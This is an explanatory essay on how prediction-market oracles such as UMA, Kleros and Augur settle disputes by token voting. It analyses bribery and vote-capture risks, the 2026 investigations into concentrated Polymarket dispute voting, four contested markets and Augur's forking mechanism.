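The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. That spot's only advantage was that people expected one another to think of it. Economists call such a choice a focal point, or Schelling point.

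Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed an oracle called SchellingCoin that works on this principle. In an example from *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021), every coin holder votes in secret on whether it rained in Paris that morning. Those in the majority gain 10% of their coins, and the others lose 10%. A voter who expects everyone else to report the truth does best by reporting it too.

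Under the same rule, a voter can profit by voting against their own belief. A coin holder who trusts the gauge inside Paris, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority will follow the airport's summary, gains 2% on average by voting No and loses 2% by voting Yes. When one gauge shows 0.2 millimetres and the other shows nothing, it is not obvious which answer other voters would choose, though nobody would face this choice after heavy rain.

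Rahman and colleagues describe how early prediction markets such as Truthcoin (2014) and Augur (2015) settled questions by vote. UMA's token holders vote only on disputes, so they see few of the questions with an obvious focal point.

### How a UMA vote works

UMA token holders must stake their tokens before they can vote. There is no minimum stake, and tokens bought after a vote has started still count if the buyer stakes them before the hidden voting ends. Withdrawing staked tokens takes seven days, during which they earn nothing and cannot be used to vote.

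Voters then have 24 hours to commit a hidden vote. Each voter's software combines the vote with a secret random number and publishes a fingerprint of the result. Without the random number, anyone could compute the fingerprints of "Yes" and "No" and see which one matched the published fingerprint. In the next 24 hours, voters reveal their votes and random numbers, and the contract checks them against the fingerprints.

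UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says that hiding the votes makes each token holder vote independently. This is only partly true, because UMA also provides chat channels where voters argue about disputes, and its voting site shows a language model's summary of the comments. UMA warns that some commenters are trying to profit and that the comments are summarised without fact-checking. It also suggests looking at the market's odds and doing extra research before voting against strong odds. The odds, which traders can move, can therefore become a focal point.

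An answer wins only if at least 5 million tokens vote and 65% of all staked tokens back it, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*. Staked tokens that do not vote therefore count against every answer. Figures in *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, a June 2026 proposal posted under the name "Lee | RL", imply that about 19.8 million tokens were staked, so an answer needed about 12.9 million and the 5 million minimum had no effect.

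If no answer gets enough support, the question goes to another round. It can be deleted after four failed rounds according to UMA's documentation, or five according to *Increase SPAT to 65%*, the 2025 proposal that raised the threshold from 50%. According to the proposal, the change makes an attack more expensive because forcing through a false answer takes more tokens, but it also means that fewer tokens are needed to block a true one. Turnout in 2025 averaged 92% of staked tokens, and at that level anyone with more than 27% of the stake can stop the rest from reaching 65%. At the lowest turnout that year, 67%, about 97% of the tokens voted would have to back the same answer.

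The proposal also reports that 14 votes in the previous year failed to reach the old threshold. The leading answer had an average of 45% of the stake behind it. Thirteen passed in the second round, with an average of 77%, and the last passed in the third with 59%. The proposal presents this as voters converging on a stronger consensus. More time, better arguments or higher turnout may have helped. But the first round also shows everyone which answer is ahead, and voters are paid to join the majority, so voters who simply followed the leader would have produced the same pattern.

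### Rewards and penalties

UMA pays stakers newly issued tokens whether or not they vote correctly. In June 2026 this came to 20.7% a year, and the proposal under discussion would have reduced it to 15.1%. Voters lose 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote, and the contract divides the lost tokens among those who voted with the majority.

A voter with 10,000 tokens would earn 2,070 tokens a year at the June rate and lose 10 for each wrong vote. If holders of 5% of the stake vote wrongly and the rest vote correctly, this voter earns only about half a token for a correct vote.

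UMA originally set the penalty so that someone who staked but never voted would roughly break even. At 20.7%, a year's income covers about 207 missed votes. *Increase SPAT to 65%* counts 291 votes in 2025, and UMA had already adopted the change by May 8 of that year, so someone who never votes now loses money. In reply to the June 2026 proposal, one token holder complained that voting had become a daily task and the penalty for missing a vote was too high. Lee | RL replied that UMA aims to make "sitting out costly rather than to make voting lucrative", but was open to a separate proposal for a lower penalty.

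Because the penalty for missing a vote is the same as for voting wrongly, a voter with no time to read the evidence still has an incentive to guess what the majority will say. High turnout is therefore poor evidence that many people checked the answer. A smaller penalty for abstaining would lower turnout, but the remaining votes would be more informative.

### How Kleros draws jurors

Kleros, a dispute-resolution system on Ethereum, gives each case to a small panel instead of asking every token holder. Jurors stake a token called PNK in a court that suits their skills, such as one for software or insurance. In an example from Lesaege and colleagues, six people have staked 10,000 tokens between them. The program draws five of these tokens at random, and their owners become the jury. One person owns two of the five and so gets two votes.

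Jurors risk a fixed deposit on each vote, however much they have staked in total. They read the evidence and the court's written policy, then commit and reveal their votes as in UMA. Jurors who voted for the winning answer share the fees, along with the deposits of those who did not.

A losing party can appeal to a larger panel, so a case might go from three jurors to seven and then 15. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* notes that the number of jurors and the fees both grow exponentially, so most parties will appeal only a few times or not at all.

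Jurors on every panel are paid according to the final ruling. If two of three jurors in the rain market vote No and an appeal ends in Yes, the third juror collects the fees for the whole first panel and both lost deposits. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It gives a juror reason to predict a later panel's decision as well as the other two jurors' votes. The jurors on that later panel do not yet know that they will serve, which makes it harder to strike a deal with them.

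The draw of jurors has to be fair, because anyone who controlled it could open a dispute with themselves, fill most of the seats with their own accounts and take an honest juror's deposit. In 2021, Kleros took its random numbers from Ethereum's blocks. Miners, who produced the blocks at the time, could discard a number they didn't like, but only by giving up the reward for that block.

Secret ballots do not guarantee independent judgements either. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, a forum discussion, points out that jurors could form a group, review the evidence once and all cast the same vote. This would save them work, and outsiders might never notice. Using the same language model to judge the case would have much the same effect, even if the jurors had not coordinated.

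Questions with more than two possible answers are easier to manipulate, because the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. Suppose ten jurors vote in a market on how much rain fell. If six honest jurors split evenly between 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 millimetres, the other four can win by all voting for the same false answer. To fix this, Lesaege and colleagues propose letting jurors rank the options.

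### What a buyer of influence needs

In UMA, a buyer needs 65% of the staked tokens to dictate an answer. Because staking newly bought tokens increases the total, a buyer opposed by all 19.8 million tokens already staked would need another 36.8 million, or 41% of all UMA tokens in circulation. Blocking an answer would take about 10.7 million.

This costs much less when voters are already divided. If half of the existing stake would have followed the airport gauge anyway, the holder of 400,000 No shares could secure a No with another 8.5 million tokens. The vague rule in the rain market therefore helps an attacker and also confuses honest voters.

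In Kleros, a buyer acquires a chance of winning. The table assumes two possible answers and that everyone else votes against the buyer.

| Buyer's share of the stake | Chance of a majority on a Kleros panel of 3 | Panel of 7 | Panel of 15 | Power in a UMA vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% | None if turnout is normal |
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% | 5.0% | Can block an answer if more than 5% of the stake does not vote |
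| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Can block any answer |
| 65% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% | Can dictate the answer |

A buyer with 30% of the stake would win about one in five cases before a Kleros panel of three, but could not decide any UMA result alone. The buyer may also need fewer tokens in Kleros, because only the stake in one specialised court counts. But appeals can move the case to the General Court, where every juror must also have a stake.

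A briber can control a vote without buying tokens. Once the draw is known, bribing two jurors is enough to control a panel of three, while in UMA the briber needs the holders of nearly 13 million tokens. The two jurors would lose their deposits and fees if an appeal went the other way, so they would probably demand a bribe worth more than that. After each appeal, the briber would also have to win over a larger panel.

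### A bribe that may cost nothing

An ordinary briber pays for every vote, but in January 2015 Andrew Miller devised a bribe that costs nothing if it works. Buterin (2015) set out the argument in *The P + epsilon Attack*.

A vote might pay a reward *P* to everyone in the majority and nothing to everyone else. If the true answer is Yes, a briber could promise to pay *P* plus a small extra amount, *ε*, to anyone who votes No, but only if No loses. The promise can be a smart contract that already holds the money, so voters need not trust the briber.

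| What most voters do | You vote Yes | You vote No without a bribe | You vote No with the bribe on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote Yes | *P* | 0 | *P* + *ε* |
| Vote No | 0 | *P* | *P* |

Without the bribe, you do best by voting for whichever side you expect to win. With it, you do better by voting No whichever side wins. If most people vote Yes, you get *P* + *ε* instead of *P*, and if most vote No, you get *P* instead of nothing. Everyone else faces the same choice, so everyone votes No, and the briber owes nothing because No wins.

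The voters need not believe that the attack will succeed, because the briber bears the risk of failure. With 1,000 voters, the most the briber could owe is $5,489, if 499 people vote No and lose and each is owed the $10 reward plus an extra $1. Someone holding 400,000 No shares would gladly risk that sum.

Under UMA's penalties, an even smaller promise per token would be enough. When Yes wins with exactly 65% of the stake and everyone else votes No, each Yes voter gains about 0.05% and each No voter loses 0.1%. A promise of 0.16% of a voter's stake would more than cover the difference. If the attack failed, the briber would owe about 11,100 tokens in total.

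Buterin's argument depends on most voters caring only about their payment from this one vote, but some will vote honestly anyway. He notes that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory and has survived, perhaps because there is enough altruism to leave an attacker unsure of success.

Traders on the other side can respond as well. Suppose someone with Yes shares promises *P* + *ε* to everyone who votes Yes and loses. Each voter now earns more by being in the minority, whichever side that is. The vote should then split almost evenly, and the trader who promised to compensate the losing side has to pay. Under UMA's 65% rule, such a vote would be inconclusive. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests that even the basic SchellingCoin may be somewhat resistant to these attacks.

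### Williams and Peterson's objection

Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, object to the whole approach. Schelling was describing people who could not talk to one another or make binding agreements, but token holders can talk in chat rooms and enforce deals with smart contracts. UMA had about 280 voters on average in December 2024 (O'Reilly, Poettcker and Coleman, *UMA Emissions Reduction*), so a deal would not have required many people.

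A coalition large enough to win also faces no penalty for lying, because the contract rewards the coalition's members for agreeing and takes tokens from voters who told the truth. Williams and Peterson conclude that paying voters to match the majority cannot make honesty the best choice once they can form coalitions.

Their alternative lets the oracle's customers punish liars. A customer pays the token holders in advance, and the most popular answer wins. Before the next question, the customer removes every token whose owner lied, and those tokens never earn fees again. A majority can still force through one false answer, but it loses its future income. This works only if the lost value exceeds what the liars gain, including from their bets. The customers must also have good reason to punish honestly. Williams and Peterson count an answer as true only if it is common knowledge, which roughly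 means that anyone can quickly check it online. The correct answer for the rain market, with its two conflicting gauges, might then be "Invalid".

### Replies to the objection

Hidden voting does less against bribes than the other usual defences. It stops people from copying a large holder, but the votes become public at the reveal, and a briber's contract can then pay those who voted as the briber wanted. Lesaege and colleagues planned to let Kleros jurors replace a hidden vote until the deadline. A juror who had shown a briber one vote could then switch to another, but this does not help against a bribe that the contract pays after the reveal. Keeping the ballots secret permanently would make such contracts harder to write, but the public would lose the right to inspect who voted for what.

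Random draws are more useful, because nobody can make a private deal with jurors who have not been chosen. A briber can get around this with a public offer to whoever is drawn. The offer must cover possible appeals too, since Kleros pays jurors according to the final ruling. Buterin considered a similar scheme, in which each round of voting decides who earned the rewards in the round before. He found that an attacker can pay everyone to lie in one distant round instead of corrupting every later round. Voters in the round before the distant one will expect the lies and lie as well, and so on back to the present.

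Larger deposits make bribery more expensive. Paul Sztorc, who designed Truthcoin, proposed taking more of the losing side's deposits the closer the vote is, up to all of them in a near tie. A UMA voter with 10,000 staked tokens loses 10 for being on the losing side of such a vote. If the whole stake were at risk, a briber would have to promise about a thousand times as much. But honest voters would face the same penalty, and few people would risk all their tokens to vote on a question about 0.2 millimetres of drizzle. Buterin accepts in a follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, that an attacker with enough money can still capture these votes.

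Voters could also try to make the briber pay by agreeing to split their votes, with 51% voting Yes and 49% voting No. The true answer, Yes, would win, and the briber would have to pay the 49%. But Buterin points out that each voter would rather be among the 49%, so the agreement fails and No wins.

UMA relies mainly on the value of its token to deter attacks. Its documentation assumes that the token would become worthless if an attacker bought or bribed a majority and forced through a false ruling. According to the same documentation, this is probably not entirely true, and the attacker could still sell the tokens for something afterwards. The seven-day withdrawal delay gives the price time to fall before the attacker can sell.

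This is a strong defence against someone who buys the votes. A buyer who staked 36.8 million tokens and saw the price fall by 30% would lose the value of 11 million tokens at the original price. Attacking a single $1 million market would therefore lose money unless the token were very cheap, although the buyer could use the same tokens on several disputed markets in one round.

The prospect of a fall in price is a much weaker defence against bribery. A voter with 10,000 tokens would lose the equivalent of 3,000 in the same fall, but their vote affects that loss only if it decides the result. If No is likely to win, an honest vote for Yes costs at least 10 tokens in penalties. The fall in price is therefore a reason to vote Yes only for someone with at least a one in 300 chance of casting the deciding vote. Few small holders have that chance, but a holder with 10% of the stake easily might.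 Concentrated ownership therefore gives the largest voters a reason to refuse a private deal, although it also makes such a deal easier to arrange.

### One vote per person

Giving each person one vote would stop the rich from buying extra votes, but this is hard to enforce on a blockchain, which records accounts rather than the people who own them. One person can open a thousand accounts in an afternoon and vote from each, which is known as a Sybil attack. Token-weighted voting avoids the problem because 10,000 tokens carry the same weight in one account as they do spread across a thousand.

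To count people, the system needs proof that each account belongs to a different person. Lesaege and colleagues planned to use a register called Proof of Humanity for some Kleros courts. Each registered person could cast at most one vote in a case. Someone with 30% of the stake would then hold at most one seat on a panel of three, and could no longer form a majority alone.

The register also needs judges to decide whether an entry is a duplicate or an invented person, and Kleros jurors do this in a Humanity Court. Lesaege and colleagues kept token-weighted draws for that court because fake people on the register could otherwise help admit more. A token buyer who captured the Humanity Court and the courts above it could still fill the register with false entries and use them to control the courts that count people rather than tokens.

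Registration also limits who can judge. Lesaege and colleagues accept that it adds friction and would keep the token-weighted method for courts whose qualified jurors have not registered. Nethermind's *Mechanism for curation of jurors* discusses using more information about jurors' identities to resist attacks, but each extra requirement excludes some people who could have judged well.

The loss of privacy may be worse. To show that an applicant is a real person who has not already registered, a register needs something hard to fake, such as an identity document or a video of the applicant's face. If the register publicly links that person to an account, anyone can look up the account's holdings and past votes. In the rain market, a trader could then check whether a juror's account holds No shares, but could also identify the juror and threaten them.

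Even a perfect register cannot show whether people control their own votes. An attacker can pay people to register and hand over their keys, or offer them the bribe described above. A juror with one vote and a small stake loses little if the token's price falls.

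## What happened when token holders decided disputes

Most of UMA's voters are anonymous, but the blockchain records their votes and Polymarket's trades. In May 2026, three news organisations used these records to investigate who decides disputes, and two of them checked whether the voters had bets on the results.

### Who casts the votes

The Wall Street Journal's investigation, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), found that the ten largest wallets, or blockchain accounts, cast more than half of the votes in most disputes, according to the summary in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). Bloomberg looked further back and found that nine wallets had cast roughly half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years, as Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar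 Polymarket Disputes* reports. In October 2025, Rahman and colleagues had put the share of the five largest wallets at 45.6%.

The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that in mid-2025 the top ten voters held about 6.5 million tokens, or 30% of the average turnout. In the other figures, ten wallets or fewer held about half of the vote. Five wallets cannot hold more than the top ten, so either large holders bought heavily that summer or the analysts counted differently.

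But one wallet can vote for many people. A startup called UMA.rocks pools its members' tokens and lets a committee decide how to vote with them. UMA.rocks has cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes, according to *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026).

An answer needs 65% of all staked tokens to win, so half of the votes cast is not enough to dictate one. At the average turnout for 2025, the nine wallets would have had 46% of staked tokens and needed about two in five of the remaining votes. However, no answer could have reached 65% without votes from some of them, so together they had a veto.

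The token is also cheap. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), a Barron's investigation, gives a price of $0.51 in May 2026 and a total market value of about $46 million. At that price, the 10.7 million tokens needed to block any answer would cost about $5.5 million. The 36.8 million needed to dictate an answer, even if every existing staker opposed it, would cost about $19 million. Buying that many tokens would push the price up.

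By comparison, the 230 Polymarket contracts that went to a UMA vote in April 2026 had a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion, according to Outlook Money. The amount an attacker could win is much smaller, because volume counts a share again each time someone sells it.

### Voters with bets of their own

The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the answer. The rate was higher in Barron's random sample of 50 disputed markets from a four-month period, where at least one voter had an active bet in 36 of them.

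The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since a result of 36 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 58% to 83%. The two investigations covered different periods and may have used different methods to link voters to bets. Even the lower figure is high for a body that Polymarket's website describes as "an impartial arbiter".

In all 36 markets, the voters with bets voted for the answer that would pay them. Honest voters would often do the same, because someone who believes that it rained in Paris will both buy Yes shares and vote Yes. Trading also continues during a vote, so a voter who changes their mind can sell their old shares before voting.

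UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Checking whether they changed the outcome is sensible, but it misses the influence a large voter can have on others. Devor describes a $12 million market on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping, China's president, in March 2026. On March 29, a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the odds of Yes climbed to 96.5% without any fresh news. A voter in that position could profit whatever the final ruling by buying Yes shares before the announcement and selling them afterwards, though Devor does not report that this voter did so.

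Polymarket told Barron's that the penalty for voting with the losing side creates "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome. The penalty is 0.1% of the voter's stake, so even a voter with 10% of all staked tokens would lose only about 2,000 tokens, worth roughly $1,000. A bet of a few thousand dollars could easily outweigh that loss.

Some voters defend the practice openly. UMA.rocks removed a committee member known as Scout after allegations of market manipulation. Scout denied the allegations but admitted to routinely voting on disputes while betting on them, and argued that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research. Scout has a point, given how little UMA pays for a careful vote. But a bet gives a voter a reason to look for evidence on one side and to vote for that side even if the evidence is weak. Traders could do the same research and publish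 it for others to judge, as lawyers do, without voting themselves.

### How much 0.2% amounts to

Polymarket also points out that disputes are rare. Only 0.21% of its markets led to a UMA vote in the year to May 2026. But the number of disputes is growing. More than 1,150 markets had been disputed in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

The disputed markets are also unusually large. According to ReadOn, Polymarket's trading in the first quarter of 2026 came to $26.2 billion, or about $8.7 billion a month. The contracts disputed in April had over $1 billion in volume, equal to more than a tenth of an average month's trading. The comparison is rough because some of the trading in those contracts took place before April, but it suggests that token holders decide a far larger share of trading volume than of markets.

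### Why winning almost every vote proves little

Bloomberg found that the nine wallets had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position", as quoted in Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. Critics read this as a sign that the wallets' owners had captured the voting, but the owners could equally have won because they judged the disputes well.

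Suppose that 95 of 100 disputes have an answer that anyone can check, such as whether a match has finished. Nine honest and careful voters would agree on all 95 and win them. Nine dishonest voters would probably vote the same way in those 95, where a lie would be obvious, and try to sway only the five unclear ones. Either group's combined weight would usually decide those five, so either group could win all 100.

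If the nine vote together, they also have almost no chance of losing. They hold half of the votes, so no other answer can reach 65% of the stake, and the worst outcome for them is a round with no winner. Their winning record is therefore largely due to their size and their habit of voting together.

That habit has several possible explanations. The voters may read the same evidence and reach the same view, have a common owner, or make private agreements. They may also be guessing how the others will vote. Hochgürtel (2026) argues in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that disputes seldom have an obvious answer, because otherwise the parties would have had little to argue about. Voters may then settle on a shared misconception, which Hochgürtel calls a phony focal point.

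To tell whether UMA's rulings reflect capture or competence, someone would have to decide the disputed questions again without knowing how UMA ruled or who had bet. A good place to start would be the 27 markets in which the best model tested by Wen and colleagues disagreed with UMA. Honest mistakes should help the large voters' bets about as often as they hurt them. If 15 or more of 20 mistakes helped those bets, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce such a result only about 2% of the time.

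The test should count only bets made before the event, because a voter who honestly misreads the evidence afterwards may bet and vote on that misreading, which would look the same as corruption. An older analysis by DL News has this problem. It found that prominent members of a traders' chat group had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost money in them, but good judgement about how UMA would rule could also have produced those profits. One member, who was among the top ten winners in seven such markets, denied any wrongdoing.

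### Four disputes compared

Explaining a bad ruling requires looking at the market's rule and the evidence, as well as the records of who voted and who had bets. The rules and evidence in four of the best-known disputes point to different problems.

| Market | Trading volume | Ruling | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine minerals deal, March 2025 | About $7 million | Yes | Wrong ruling; capture alleged but not shown |
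| Zelensky's suit, June 2025 | $242 million | No | Ambiguous rule |
| Strategy's bitcoin sale, May 2026 | Over $60 million | No, with 98.6% of the vote | Clarification that changed the rule |
| Iran peace deal, June 2026 | $345 million | In dispute on June 15 | Demanding rule, under which No would be defensible |

**Ukraine's minerals.** In the market mentioned earlier, the oracle accepted Yes although Ukraine had not agreed to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. The two countries did not sign one until April 30. The ruling also contradicted Polymarket's own clarification, but Polymarket refused to refund the losing traders because it did not regard the case as a market failure.

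This is the clearest wrong answer of the four. Press reports at the time carried an accusation that one large holder had cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote, from three accounts. Even if that is true, a quarter was not enough to win, so others must have voted Yes too, perhaps because they misread the evidence or expected the large holder to be on the winning side. The size of the holder's vote also does not establish that they had a bet. The case shows that a token vote can get a fairly simple fact wrong.

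**Zelensky's suit.** In this market, traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would appear in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. On June 25 he wore an outfit that the BBC and the New York Post called a suit, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. Wen and colleagues describe the outfit as a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers, which some traders refused to call a suit because the pieces did not match or there was no tie.

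Proposers submitted both Yes and No, challengers disputed both, and UMA's voters chose No. Losing traders blamed the concentration of votes, and Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. The whole supply of UMA tokens was then worth $95 million, so an attack was conceivable, but the ambiguity of "suit" is enough to explain the split. Given the press coverage, Yes was at least as natural a reading as No, though a careful voter with no bet could have chosen No. A rule that required a matching jacket and trousers, or named a news outlet whose description would count, would have prevented most of the argument.

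Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, is a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin. A prediction market would resolve to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the end of May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million.

The market was still trading, and Cross reports that Yes shares rose to 81 cents within hours. Polymarket then posted a clarification that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify", and the price fell almost to zero. Challengers disputed two proposed answers of No, but No won with 98.6% of the vote. A trader known as willo2 claims to have lost $500,000. Cross gives the volume as $175.2 million, which may cover the whole series of markets on Strategy's sales. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's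 May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) gives more than $60 million for the May contract.

The best argument for No is that a market needs a cutoff for evidence, or it could stay open for years in case someone revealed a secret sale. The rule also listed company information and blockchain data as its main sources. But the rule set no deadline for those sources, and nobody disputed that the sale took place in May. Versions of the market with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 both resolved to Yes, but they don't settle this dispute, because the sale and its disclosure both came before those deadlines.

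The majority was so large that capture by a few large wallets is unlikely to explain it. Even if the nine wallets cast half of the vote and all chose No, the other voters must have chosen No by about 97% to 3%. Many of those voters may have held No shares, as some traders alleged. A simpler explanation is that Polymarket had told everyone which answer to expect. Similarly, in the Trump–Xi market, dozens of voters switched after Polymarket announced that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. That market resolved to No despite Trump's statement.

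The voters' reading was defensible given the clarification. The clarification itself was much harder to defend, because it changed the question from when Strategy sold to when the public found out, despite Polymarket's policy against changing a question's intent. If anyone captured this market, they would have needed to influence the people who write the clarifications, not the token holders. Willo2 suspects that insiders profited this way but has not shown it.

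**Peace with Iran.** In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the market's rule required a "permanent" end to hostilities. On June 15, the dispute was with the token holders to decide.

The wording favours No, since an interim agreement is by definition not final. A No would therefore be weak evidence of capture, even if every large voter held No shares. A Yes would need a good explanation, such as a clause in the agreement that ended the fighting for good. The rule should still have specified whether the two governments only had to declare the peace permanent, because no one can verify on the day of signing that it will be.

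### The lawsuit and the stalled reforms

In July 2026, two investors sued Polymarket over the Strategy market. According to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026), they argue that Polymarket resolved the market wrongly, because Strategy's own filing disclosed the sale. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reports the broader allegation that Polymarket's process for finding the truth is open to manipulation. The claims were untested when these reports appeared on July 8 and 9.

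The narrower claim, about the sale, looks easier to prove because it depends mainly on the rule, the filing and the clarification. To show manipulation, the investors would need evidence about anonymous voters and their motives.

Polymarket can point to its terms of use, which say that it "is not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts". Chepkova explains that outsourcing the decisions also served a legal purpose, by strengthening Polymarket's argument that its international site is a decentralised system beyond the reach of the US derivatives regulator. But the more a clarification determines the result, the harder it is for Polymarket to argue that someone else made the decision.

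Courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can recognise and enforce the award of an arbitrator, a private judge the parties have agreed to use. Hochgürtel contends that a UMA ruling is not such an award, because UMA pays its voters to predict one another's votes rather than to weigh reasons. If courts accept this argument, they would have less reason to defer to the vote and could interpret the market's rule for themselves.

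Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" at a Harvard Business School event in March 2026 and promised improvements without giving details. In 2025, Polymarket and Risk Labs had confirmed plans to improve or replace it. But Eigen Labs, which was working with them on the update, told Bloomberg that the project was "on pause". Eigen Labs' founder, Sreeram Kannan, said Polymarket had been concentrating on expanding its markets and that his company had not worked on the project for several months.

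Competitors settle markets without token votes. Kalshi's staff settle its markets under rules filed with a federal regulator. Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, launched markets in May 2026 that its validators settle with automated newsfeed software, according to The Defiant. Token holders who might have bet on a Hyperliquid market therefore don't decide its outcome, but they also can't vote to correct a misreading of the news.

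Polymarket was still using its two-challenge process in December. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that a market on activity in wallets attributed to Bitcoin's anonymous creator went to final review after challengers disputed two proposals to resolve it as Yes.

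## Repeated appeals and splitting the token

Polymarket's process ends with UMA's vote, so traders who think the voters got it wrong cannot appeal further. Augur, a prediction market that opened on Ethereum in 2018, lets people challenge an answer repeatedly if they post a larger bond each time. If the bonds grow large enough, Augur splits its token into one version for each possible answer, and every holder has to choose one.

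### Augur's dispute rounds

*Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018) sets out the original rules. Whoever creates a market names a reporter, who has three days after the event to submit the first answer and must stake at least 0.35 REP, Augur's token, on it. If the reporter misses the deadline, anyone can answer instead. Holders of REP then have seven days to dispute the answer by staking tokens towards a bond on a different one. Many people can contribute to the same bond, and they get their tokens back if it isn't filled in time.

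After a successful challenge, the new answer must have exactly twice as much staked on it as all the other answers combined, and this determines the size of the bond. If *A* is the total staked so far and *S* is the part already on the challenger's answer, the bond *B* must satisfy *S* + *B* = 2(*A* − *S*), so *B* = 2*A* − 3*S*.

Suppose that the reporter in the rain market answers No with 1 REP, and that two camps then keep overturning each other.

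| Round | New answer | Bond (REP) | Total on Yes | Total on No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | No | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | Yes | 24 | 32 | 16 |

No's supporters would now need to stake another 48 REP to restore it. If they don't do so within a week, Yes becomes final, and the people who staked 32 REP on Yes share the 16 staked on No. Each earns a 50% return, whichever round they joined in, so a meteorologist who posted the first 2 REP gets back 3, and whoever posted 24 in the fifth round gets back 36. Since a losing challenger forfeits the whole bond, challenging makes sense only with a better than two-in-three chance of winning, much as with UMA's single bond.

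From the third round on, each bond is twice the one before. A bond of at least 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 of the 11 million tokens, starts a fork, which is Augur's name for splitting the token. The two camps in the table would reach that threshold in round 19. If they started from the minimum first stake of 0.35 REP, they would need 20 rounds, and the last bond would be about 275,250 REP. No dispute can last more than 20 rounds, because bonds grow most slowly when the same two answers keep replacing each other.

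With a 50% return, one person can fill the bonds on both sides and lose almost nothing. Someone who posted all five bonds in the table would put in 47 REP and get back 48. They could hold up a market for months at little cost beyond tying up the tokens. Williams and Peterson instead pay the winners 40% and destroy the rest of the losing stake, so the same person would get back only 44.8 REP. Augur's second version, launched in 2020, also pays 40% on correct stakes in a fork, according to the guide *Migratable objects in Augur*.

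Repeated rounds also give a dishonest source more chances to mislead people. Peterson and colleagues describe a market creator who names her own website as the source and changes its answer every week. Honest people who check the page would challenge first for one answer and then for the other, and some would lose their stakes. Peterson and colleagues suggest that holders warn one another and settle such markets as "Invalid". Fixing the date on which the evidence counts, and saving a copy of the page, would deal with this trick more directly.

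### How a fork settles a market

A fork over the rain market would create three versions of Augur, called universes, for the answers Yes, No and Invalid. In the Invalid universe, Yes and No shares pay the same. Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one universe, and they cannot move them back. Tokens already staked in the dispute can go only to the universe for the answer they were staked on. The universe that receives the most tokens determines the payout.

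Tokens in the other versions still exist, but Peterson and colleagues expect them to become worthless, because traders won't bet in a version where the reporters have lied, and without traders token holders earn no fees. By this reasoning, a holder should choose the true answer even if the false one looks likely to win the fork.

The expectation that a fork would favour the truth also affects the earlier rounds. Nobody should want to post the last bond before a fork on a false answer, and somebody should be willing to post it on a true one to earn 40%. Knowing this, people should behave the same way in the round before, and so on back to the first report. Williams and Peterson prove that this argument holds as long as at least one token holder has no stake on the false answer and everyone knows that. In theory, the threat of a fork is therefore enough to keep the first reporter honest, and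 Augur should almost never need to fork.

### When lying costs more than it earns

A fork works through the same threat as Williams and Peterson's scheme, in which tokens that backed a false answer never earn fees again. In their model, a repeated game between users and token holders, lying is unprofitable if

*I* < ½(*p* − *p*′)*T*

Here *I* is everything the liars stand to gain, including from side bets made on other sites or in private, *T* is the number of tokens, *p* is the price of a token that users still trust, and *p*′ is the price of one they have abandoned. The half is there because a false answer can win only if the holders of at least half the tokens lie or stay silent. Williams and Peterson call this the economic soundness condition.

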